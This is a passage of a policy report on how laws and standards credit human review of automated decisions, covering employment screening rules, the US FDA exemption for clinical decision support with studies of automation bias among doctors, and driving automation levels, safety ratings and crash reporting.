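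The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, as announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had not adopted its own position in late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), and negotiations cannot begin until it does. The current Article 22 remains in force.

### New York City's Local Law 144

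Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer using such a tool must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the previous year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

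These duties apply only if the tool's score, classification or recommendation is "used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules narrow that phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a person's judgement.

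The law applies if an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 40% and an interview and a work sample 30% each. It probably does not apply if the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview.

The official weights may also differ from how much each factor actually affects the outcome. If the score and the interview each count for half, neither officially outweighs the other. But if interviewers give every candidate four out of five, the tool's score determines the entire ranking. The employer could still argue that the law does not apply.

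An employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to justify that to anyone in advance. It doesn't register the tool, publish its reasoning or tell applicants. Under the EU AI Act, a provider claiming an exemption must at least appear in a public database.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers complied. They had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. Only 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit, and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice.

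Those figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some may not have used a screening tool and others may have decided that their recruiters had enough discretion. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell these employers from ones that ignore the law. The study is therefore better evidence that compliance is hard to check than that employers violate the law.

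An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, also found problems with enforcement. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but received only two in about two years. Staff at the city's hotline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. Applicants who don't know that a tool ranked them also have little reason to call.

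### California's three conditions

California's privacy agency defines human involvement in more detail. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, healthcare and work, including dismissals. They apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet all three conditions:

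- They know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- They review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If nobody meets all three, the business must tell people before it uses the technology and, on request, explain how it used the output. It must usually also let people opt out, though it can sometimes instead let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

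The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to meet these duties. Earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. Dropping that phrase made the human's role far more important, because a tool can now strongly influence a decision and still be exempt.

The three conditions would exclude a manager who cannot interpret a score or has no power to reject it. They require an analysis but not a correct one, so a business does not have to measure how many errors its reviewers correct or add.

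Separate California regulations on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, also cover systems that *facilitate* a human decision. An employer that is exempt from the privacy rules because a manager decides may therefore still have to keep records about the same tool. Canada's directive on government decisions is similarly broad.

### A manager who accepts 98% of dismissals

Suppose a delivery company's software recommends dismissing 1,000 couriers in a year. A manager makes each final decision, accepting 980 recommendations and rejecting 20. Local Law 144 would not apply, because it covers only hiring and promotion, but its test is still a useful comparison. The table shows the likely results depending on whether the manager reviews each case carefully or just clicks "confirm".

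| Test | Careful review | Clicking "confirm" |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably outside, but the 98% could invite a challenge | Inside, because the review is symbolic |
| Local Law 144's threshold, if extended to dismissals | Outside, if the software's output doesn't outweigh every other factor or overrule a conclusion based on them | Inside, because the manager relies on the output alone |
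| California's rules | Outside, if the manager meets all three conditions | Inside, because the manager analyses nothing |

None of the tests sets a maximum acceptance rate. The SCHUFA judgment comes closest, because 98% could well count as "almost all cases". But the Court was concerned about a gap between a scoring agency and a lender, so its reasoning would apply less clearly inside one company. The reasoning would fit better if an outside vendor calculated a risk score for each courier and sent it to the employer.

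All three results differ between the left and right columns, but the company's summary statistics are the same in both. An investigator would need other records to tell the two managers apart.

### Why the override rate is not enough

The 20 rejections could mean very different things. The table uses invented figures for three companies, each with 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which were rejected. A recommendation counts as wrong if the courier did nothing that justifies dismissal.

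| Per 1,000 recommendations | Good software, careful manager | Poor software, empty review | Good software, arbitrary overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations the manager rejects | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Right recommendations the manager rejects | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total overrides | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 200 | 40 |

The first manager prevents most unfair dismissals. The second makes no difference to the number of errors, and the third doubles it. All three override 2% of the software's recommendations, so a low override rate proves neither that the software is good nor that the review is ineffective. A minimum rate would not help much, since a manager could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

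Time per case gives some evidence of whether a human really decides. A thousand reviews a year take a little over eight hours at 30 seconds each, but 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, at half an hour each. Thirty seconds is too short to read a file with 20 pages of delivery records and messages. A long review is weaker evidence, because the manager might have left the file open while doing something else.

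The company should also log which evidence the manager could open and which they opened before deciding. A manager who sees only "recommend dismissal: high confidence" cannot find out that a courier missed deliveries because the company's app had crashed. The courier's own account of what happened is especially valuable to the manager, since it may be the only evidence that didn't pass through the company's systems.

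Written reasons help if they mention facts from the case. A manager could write "I agree with the assessment" without reading anything, whereas "The courier said the road was closed, and the city's notice confirms it" shows that the manager looked beyond the score. The company should record reasons for acceptances as well as overrides, because most dismissals happen when the manager accepts the software's recommendation. Recording the manager's view before the manager sees the recommendation would be better still, although it would take longer.

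Even thorough records show only that a manager did the work, not how well. To judge that, an auditor would have to investigate a random sample of cases independently and compare the results with the manager's decisions. The sample needs to include accepted recommendations, because most of the second company's mistakes are there.

### Rewarding review or paying for a signature

Thresholds like these exempt trivial tools. A manager who uses a spreadsheet to add up missed deliveries should not need an independent audit or an opt-out procedure. The thresholds also give employers a reason to keep a person with real authority in charge. If a company had the same duties however carefully its managers reviewed cases, it might automate dismissals completely to save the managers' salaries.

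Having a person decide can also have value beyond accuracy. A courier can explain an unusual situation to a manager, who can be held responsible for ignoring it. Article 22 reflects this by giving people a right to human intervention even where it allows automated decisions.

If no one checks, a company can get the same exemption for a signature as for a proper review. In the example, clicking "confirm" takes the company about one working day a year, while careful review takes three months. These laws can also take a company from the full set of duties to none, whereas in the Krafft-Zweig matrix a recruiter might move a CV tool down by one class.

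The GDPR handles this somewhat better than Local Law 144, because its accountability principle requires organisations to be able to show that they comply. A court rejected Uber's account of its review team for lack of evidence, but only after drivers had lost their income and brought a case.

A better rule would presume that the software makes the decision unless the employer's records show otherwise. Employers could still be required to tell people about the tool in either case, since a short notice is easy to give and lets people ask for the evidence. The heavier duties, such as audits and opt-outs, could still depend on how much the human contributes. This would add some work for employers whose managers already review carefully, but they would have most of the records they need anyway.

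## Medical AI and the clinician who is expected to check it

US medical device law can also exempt software because a person makes the decision. The exemption depends on whether the developer intends clinicians to be able to check the software's advice, so nobody has to show that clinicians actually check it. There is also unusually good evidence from medicine about what happens when clinicians try to check such advice.

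### The medical software matrix

In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, agreed on a risk matrix for software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a hardware device. The categories run from I, with the lowest impact on patients, to IV, with the highest.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
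|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Output that treats or diagnoses leads to immediate or near-term action. Output that drives care helps a clinician diagnose or treat, or guides the next test. Output that informs care, such as a list of options, does not trigger immediate or near-term action. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. In a serious condition, good decisions are still important, for example to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, but a delay of minutes or hours usually doesn't matter.

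In the IMDRF's examples, software that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is malignant is in category IV. Software that supplies pictures and growth measurements, which a clinician combines with other information to make the diagnosis, is in category III. Giving the clinician a larger part in the decision lowers the category by one, much as involving a recruiter can lower a CV tool's class on the Krafft-Zweig matrix. But the category depends on the manufacturer's description of the intended purpose, so an "aid to diagnosis" stays in category III even if dermatologists accept everything it suggests.

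The rows of the matrix also depend partly on who uses the software. The IMDRF considers less urgent conditions safer partly because users can detect wrong recommendations. If lay people use the software for a serious condition without specialist support, the condition counts as critical.

Transparency does not change the category. The IMDRF lists both transparency and the user's ability to notice a wrong output among the things that can affect patient safety, but neither is one of the two factors in the matrix.

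IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the matrix with more detailed descriptions of autonomy and explainability. For example, software is "conditionally autonomous" if it filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. It also recommends categorising software before adding risk controls. This should stop manufacturers from claiming a lower category by adding a clinician as a safeguard, although a clinician who is part of the intended purpose from the start can still lower the category.

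The matrix is not law, and each country has its own device classes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still refers developers to the matrix, but Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of such software on 7 January 2026.

### The US exemption for advice that a clinician can review

Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device in the US if it meets all four of these conditions:

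- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a healthcare professional or gives them recommendations.
- Its developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on it.

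FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the software uses, how they built and validated the algorithm, and what is known and unknown about the particular patient. At a March town hall, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a large language model can qualify if it gives clinicians enough to review.

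Small changes to a tool can alter the result.

| Software function | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists approved asthma treatments for a doctor | Exempt, if the doctor can review the basis | Meets the other three conditions |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and history | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | Only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Does the same but also analyses spectroscopy data | Regulated | Analyses a signal |
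| Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Regulated | Too little time for review |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Regulated | Specific and time-critical output |
| Calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose for the patient | Regulated | Advises a patient, and is time-critical |

**Time pressure.** The FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review advice on a critical, time-sensitive decision. The agency looks at how soon the clinician must act. At the town hall, an official said that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still qualify for an exemption, and that use in intensive care does not by itself rule one out. The US military standard applies a similar time test to operators. But a family doctor with 15 minutes per patient may also have little time to read about an algorithm, even when the decision is not urgent.

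**Single recommendations.** Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one option, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that the agency has not explained how it will judge this. The change may matter less than it seems, because the FDA already exempted ranked lists, and a busy doctor can take the first item.

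The FDA distinguishes two forms of automation bias: following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. Skitka measured both in the flight simulation. The FDA argues that urgency makes the bias worse. Cooley objects that the agency's only source for its concern is a 2004 aerospace paper, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. One old paper is weak support for a rule about modern medicine, but newer experiments with doctors have found the same problem, including in decisions that were not urgent.

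Other critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance went beyond the law by adding conditions that Congress had not written, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The FDA asks for little evidence that clinicians can review the basis for the software's advice. It says developers "may need" to run usability tests, but has no specific recommendations on what those tests should show. A developer could therefore confirm that doctors understand an explanation without testing whether they reject wrong advice.

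### Model influence and decision consequence

The FDA has proposed a different way to account for other evidence when AI helps show whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps for establishing that a model is credible enough for a particular use. It doesn't cover drug discovery, and the FDA still labelled it a draft in June 2026.

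The company first defines the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. It then assesses the model's risk. According to DiMe, a digital medicine non-profit, this risk combines *model influence* with *decision consequence*, which are the two scales of Kandikatla and Radeljić's matrix. Finally, the company plans tests in proportion to the risk, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

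In one of the draft's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants need monitoring in hospital and which can go home. The model's influence and the consequence of a mistake are both high, so the model's risk is high. If doctors also used a reliable blood test to decide, the model's influence would be lower.

This is a better measure than whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, because it depends on what else goes into the decision. It also includes severity, which the decision-support exemption accounts for mainly through urgency. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient can therefore be exempt because the doctor has time to think, even though a bad choice could shorten the patient's life.

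A model's influence is still easy to misjudge. For example, a company could count a doctor's opinion as independent evidence even though the doctor formed it after seeing the model's output.

### The reports that an exempt tool does not owe

Under the FDA's device reporting rules, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

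Exempt software is not a device, so it is not subject to any of these reporting duties. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that it does not have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after it goes on the market. Software that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device, but if the FDA doesn't enforce the device requirements, the practical result is much the same.

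As a safeguard, the Cures Act lets the US health secretary bring a software function back under regulation after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But the secretary would need evidence, and the most obvious source is the reports that exempt developers don't have to file, a weakness the EU AI Act shares.

### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

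*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how well radiologists resist bad advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that was presented as coming from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

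| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled images right. They could check each suggestion against the whole mammogram, which was the best available evidence. The result therefore casts some doubt on the idea that access to the basis for a suggestion prevents over-reliance.

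The table also gives rough values for the first section's formula. The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of wrong suggestions and gave a wrong rating after 17.7% of right ones. Reviewers with these rates would improve a system's ratings only if more than about 28% of its suggestions were wrong, and would make the ratings worse if fewer were. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is about 51%.

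The radiologists would not necessarily miss that many cancers, because the researchers scored whether they chose the exact category, and choosing a neighbouring one doesn't always change a woman's care. The researchers also made wrong suggestions far more common than they would be with a good system. The table does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion. The experiment is strong evidence that wrong advice misleads experts, but it can't show whether AI makes screening better or worse overall.

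### Two large screening studies

The Swedish MASAI trial tested that directly. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided whom to call back for more tests.

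The German PRAIM study followed about 460,000 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The software labelled examinations that looked clearly normal. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

The MASAI results come from Hernström and colleagues (2025) and, for interval cancers, Gommers and colleagues (2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings, so they include cancers that the screening missed. The PRAIM results come from Eisemann and colleagues (2025).

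| Per 1,000 women | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| False positives | about 15 | about 14 | about 31 | about 33 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | Not reported | Not reported |

In MASAI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI and did 44% fewer readings (61,248 instead of 109,692). False positives hardly changed. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's standard for being no worse than ordinary screening but did not establish an improvement. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm.

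PRAIM found about 18% more cancers with AI, without calling back more women. Its evidence is weaker because the radiologists chose when to use the software. They may have used it more on easy examinations, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that. The software labelled 57% of examinations as normal. A programme could save a lot of work by not having people read those, but in PRAIM radiologists still read them.

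### Why screening worked better

The mammography experiment and the screening studies are compatible. Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice, while MASAI measured the total effect of advice that was mostly right. Radiologists in MASAI may well have trusted some low scores too much, but some of the cancers missed as a result would have appeared as interval cancers, and there was no sign that these increased overall.

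The human and the software also had different roles in the two studies. In the experiment, radiologists rated each image after seeing an answer. In MASAI, the software helped mainly by selecting which images a second radiologist should read. This directed radiologists' attention to the women most likely to have cancer, so the software could be useful even if they did not catch most of its errors.

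PRAIM's safety net reversed the usual order by having the radiologist judge the image first and the software check that judgment. The software raised an alert in 3,959 examinations, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists dismissed most of the alerts, so they were not just obeying the software. This order can't completely prevent automation bias, since a radiologist might read less carefully knowing that the software will check the result, but it does ensure that the radiologist forms a view before seeing the software's.

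The two studies support these particular workflows, with these systems and trained readers. A hospital that bought the same software but used it to replace one reader for every woman would be using it in a way MASAI did not test. Neither study had a group in which the AI decided alone, so neither shows that the radiologists were good at correcting it.

Mammography software has the best evidence of benefit, but it is regulated as a device in the US because software that analyses images cannot use the decision-support exemption. By contrast, a tool that recommends treatment from a patient's notes may reach doctors without any comparable study.

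### Clinicians who lose practice

A reviewer who is skilled when a hospital adopts AI may not stay skilled. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot polyps. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

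Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures (226 of 795). Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have caused part of the drop. The researchers also did not measure whether the doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Still, a fall of six percentage points among experts within months is large enough to take seriously. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI would presumably also notice fewer of the ones the AI misses.

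If so, *d*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, could fall after certification even though the software and the staff stay the same. Hospitals could check for this by having doctors do some procedures without AI and tracking the results. The FDA's independent-review condition covers the information and time a clinician has, but not whether the clinician maintains the skill to use them.

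### Doctors with and without language models

Trials of language models are more relevant to software that might be exempt, because the models mostly work from text. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to manage written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors using it.

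In the same team's earlier trial of diagnosis, published in 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely higher than the 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors with access may have rejected its correct answers, but the prompts may also have contributed to the gap, because the researchers wrote a careful one for the model while the doctors wrote their own. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4, so it is harder for a reviewer to improve on their answers and more important to know when a reviewer can.

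In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) planted errors, which neither of the other trials did. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the doctors received sound advice on every case, and the others received advice with mistakes on three of the cases. The doctors who received flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower overall. If they did as well as the first group on the three cases with sound advice, the mistakes lowered their scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

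All these doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they were free to ignore the advice. The result suggests that neither training nor a plain-language explanation is reliable protection. But the trial was small and used written cases, and real patients give doctors more chances to notice that something doesn't fit.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared almost 40,000 patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians worked with or without a language model that reviewed their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who assessed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The study did not find a significant difference in patient outcomes. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, helped run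 the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Like PRAIM's safety net, the software commented on what the clinician had already done.

### Whether a reviewable basis justifies an exemption

The exemption makes sense for software whose answer a clinician can check quickly. If a tool warns that two drugs interact and links to the relevant sentence in the official label, the doctor can read that sentence and see whether the warning is right. Requiring device review would cost the developer a lot and add little safety.

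The developer of a statistical model that recommends treatments can describe its training data, method and accuracy in trials. From this, a doctor can learn how often the model is right, but not whether it is right about a particular patient. The FDA also asks for patient-specific information, which helps but doesn't always prevent mistakes, since the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had very good information about their patients.

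Letting clinicians review the basis for a tool's advice is therefore worth requiring, but it is a poor reason to drop the other safeguards. Clinicians can have the evidence, expertise and time they need and still follow bad advice. The argument for exempting these tools anyway is that decision support can prevent many mistakes, as it seems to have done in Nairobi, and that slow or expensive regulation would keep it from patients. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the software's benefits, so developers who make it should have to show those benefits instead of assuming that doctors will catch the errors.

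A reasonable compromise would keep the exemption for tools whose answers clinicians can verify against a cited source. Developers of other tools would have to show that doctors decide better with the tool than without it, in tests that give typical users the time of a normal appointment and include some wrong recommendations. The FDA could start by recommending such tests, since it already says it may ask for usability evidence when it doubts that a tool qualifies for the exemption. Competency tests may be coming for some regulated products. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes a "competency-based" approach that the agency is considering for generative AI devices, though exempt tools would presumably fall outside it.

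Developers of exempt tools should also have to report deaths and serious injuries that their software may have contributed to. That would probably take a change in the law, but it would add little work for developers whose tools rarely cause harm, and it would give the health secretary a way to find harmful tools.

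## Driving automation and the driver who is meant to supervise

A doctor usually has at least a few minutes to question software's advice, while a driver supervising a car may have two seconds. Carmakers and regulators still rely on that driver, whose role affects how rigorously engineers must develop the car's electronics, what approval the system needs and which crashes its maker has to report.

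### Who must notice a failure

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation everywhere). The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, uses the same levels in its crash-reporting order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The levels differ mainly in who has to notice when something goes wrong.

| Level | What the system does | Who must notice a failure |
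|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | The driver, at all times |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, at all times |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | The system, which then asks the driver to take over |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions, such as within one city | The system, which must reach a safe state by itself |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | The system |

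Levels 1 and 2 count as driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. A Level 2 driver is a human on the loop.

A car's automation level describes how its maker intends to divide the driving between the system and a person, not how well the system drives. A system that can cross a city without help is still Level 2 if its maker tells drivers to keep watching. But under the US order, a prototype counts as automated driving if its maker intends it to drive by itself one day, even with a safety operator behind the wheel. Two cars with equally capable software and a person watching in each could therefore be in different classes because of their intended purpose.

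### How controllability lowers a safety level

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, gives a more precise credit for the driver. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4 and covers how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. E4 means more than about 10% of driving time.
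- *Controllability* runs from C0 to C3 and covers how many drivers, or other people involved, could avoid the harm. At C1 at least 99% could, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than 90%.

Together, the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development and testing. Hazards rated below A need only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a software fault makes a car brake hard on a busy motorway. The car behind could crash into it, so the engineers rate the hazard S3 and E4. The driver may be able to cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the driver behind may be able to brake in time.

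| Share of cases in which someone avoids the harm | Controllability | Safety level |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | C2 | ASIL C |
| 80% | C3 | ASIL D |

The percentages are invented, but the levels follow from the standard. Engineers could move the hazard from C3 to C2 by limiting how hard the software can brake. This is a sound reason to lower the level, because the limit would make the fault easier to survive.

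Controllability is close to *d* in the first section's arithmetic, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects. Engineers can test it, which makes it a better measure than "meaningful human interaction" or the control categories in the US military standard. A common test uses 20 drivers, all of whom must avoid the harm. If only 85% of drivers could do so, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be about 4%. A pass is therefore good evidence that controllability is above 85%, but C2 requires 90%. Showing 99% in the same way would take about 300 drivers with no failures.

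Such a test can also overstate how well drivers respond in everyday use. The standard lets engineers assume that drivers are fit, licensed and careful, although engineers must also consider foreseeable misuse. Someone in a short experiment is probably more alert than a commuter whose car has steered itself every day for a year. If that commuter has both feet off the pedals, the same braking fault might be rated C3.

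In a Level 4 car, no driver can help, so engineers can count only on other road users to avoid harm. Having no driver therefore tends to raise the safety level required under ISO 26262. That standard covers only malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, for example when software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle.

### What the claimed level changes in the United States

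US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves driver assistance before it goes on sale. Automated driving can require more permission. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes the first commercial exemption for robotaxis, which the federal regulator granted to Zoox in July. Zoox needed it because its cars do not meet parts of eight federal safety standards, including those on mirrors and windscreen wipers. The company still needs permission from individual states. California, for example, requires permits for automated driving but not for driver assistance.

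The reporting duties also differ, but both types of system fall under the federal order if they were in use at any point from 30 seconds before a crash to the end of the crash. This window stops a maker from leaving a crash out of its reports because the system switched itself off just before impact.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
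| A vehicle needs towing, but none of the above happens | No report | Within five days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Monthly |

If a Level 2 car hits a barrier and needs towing, but nobody is hurt and no air bag deploys, its maker does not have to report the crash. The maker of a driverless car would have to report the same crash within five days. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's page on the crash data, explains that the reporting criteria are stricter for automated driving to account for the higher level of automation.

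These thresholds alone make it misleading to compare the number of reports for each type of system. There are several other problems:

- Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, so a maker may never hear about a crash unless the owner contacts it.
- Some cars transmit detailed crash data automatically, while others record very little.
- Companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive.
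- Several reports can describe the same crash, and companies have sometimes put a system in the wrong category.

Suppose one company reports 100 crashes over a billion miles and another reports 10 over 50 million miles. The company with fewer reports has twice the crash rate. If its cars transmit no data, the real rate could be much higher.

The order therefore requires the least information about systems whose safety depends on a person noticing mistakes. A manufacturer that collects little data also looks safer, much as a Canadian department can lower its risk score by not knowing an answer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, argues in a commentary that incomplete reporting has made the risks of automation harder to reduce.

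### Europe approves the supervision too

European authorities approve driver assistance before drivers can use it. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after more than 18 months of testing. BMW and Ford already had approvals for systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but Tesla's does more of the driving. According to Electrek (2026), an electric vehicle news site, Tesla's system counts as Level 2 under UN Regulation 171. The driver keeps full legal responsibility, and the maker must take measures against over-reliance.

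A Tesla with this system uses sensors to check whether drivers are watching the road and have their hands free to take the wheel. The car warns inattentive drivers and can eventually lock them out of the system temporarily. The system stays at Level 2 because a human supervises it, but the maker also has to enforce that supervision. California's privacy rules, by comparison, let a business claim that a manager reviews decisions without measuring whether the manager pays attention.

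RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with data from Teslas without the system. It now requires reports monthly instead of yearly. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

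This record is encouraging but doesn't tell us much about deaths. Roughly one person dies for every 200 million kilometres driven on Dutch roads, so ordinary drivers would probably also cover 24 million kilometres without a death. RDW doesn't explain which incidents it considers relevant. It has also become slightly more cautious. It called the system safer than other driver assistance when it announced the approval, but by June it described the system as "at least as safe".

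Other governments wanted stricter supervision. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that an update warns drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, where that speed is legal. Looking away during a manoeuvre now counts as a full violation. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving and now lets drivers set it at most 10% above the speed limit, down from 50%.

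An EU committee may vote on Tesla's assisted driving system on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France opposed an earlier version but will now vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If the committee rejects the system, the approvals from the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries will become invalid. The Danish road authority says the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*.

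In the US, Tesla has recently relaxed its reminders to drivers. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a congressman asked the regulator whether Tesla's monitoring works. Forty-three videos can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, and Tesla's European software is different. But a sleeping driver will not notice any failure, even if the same person would do well in a controllability test.

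### The death in Tempe

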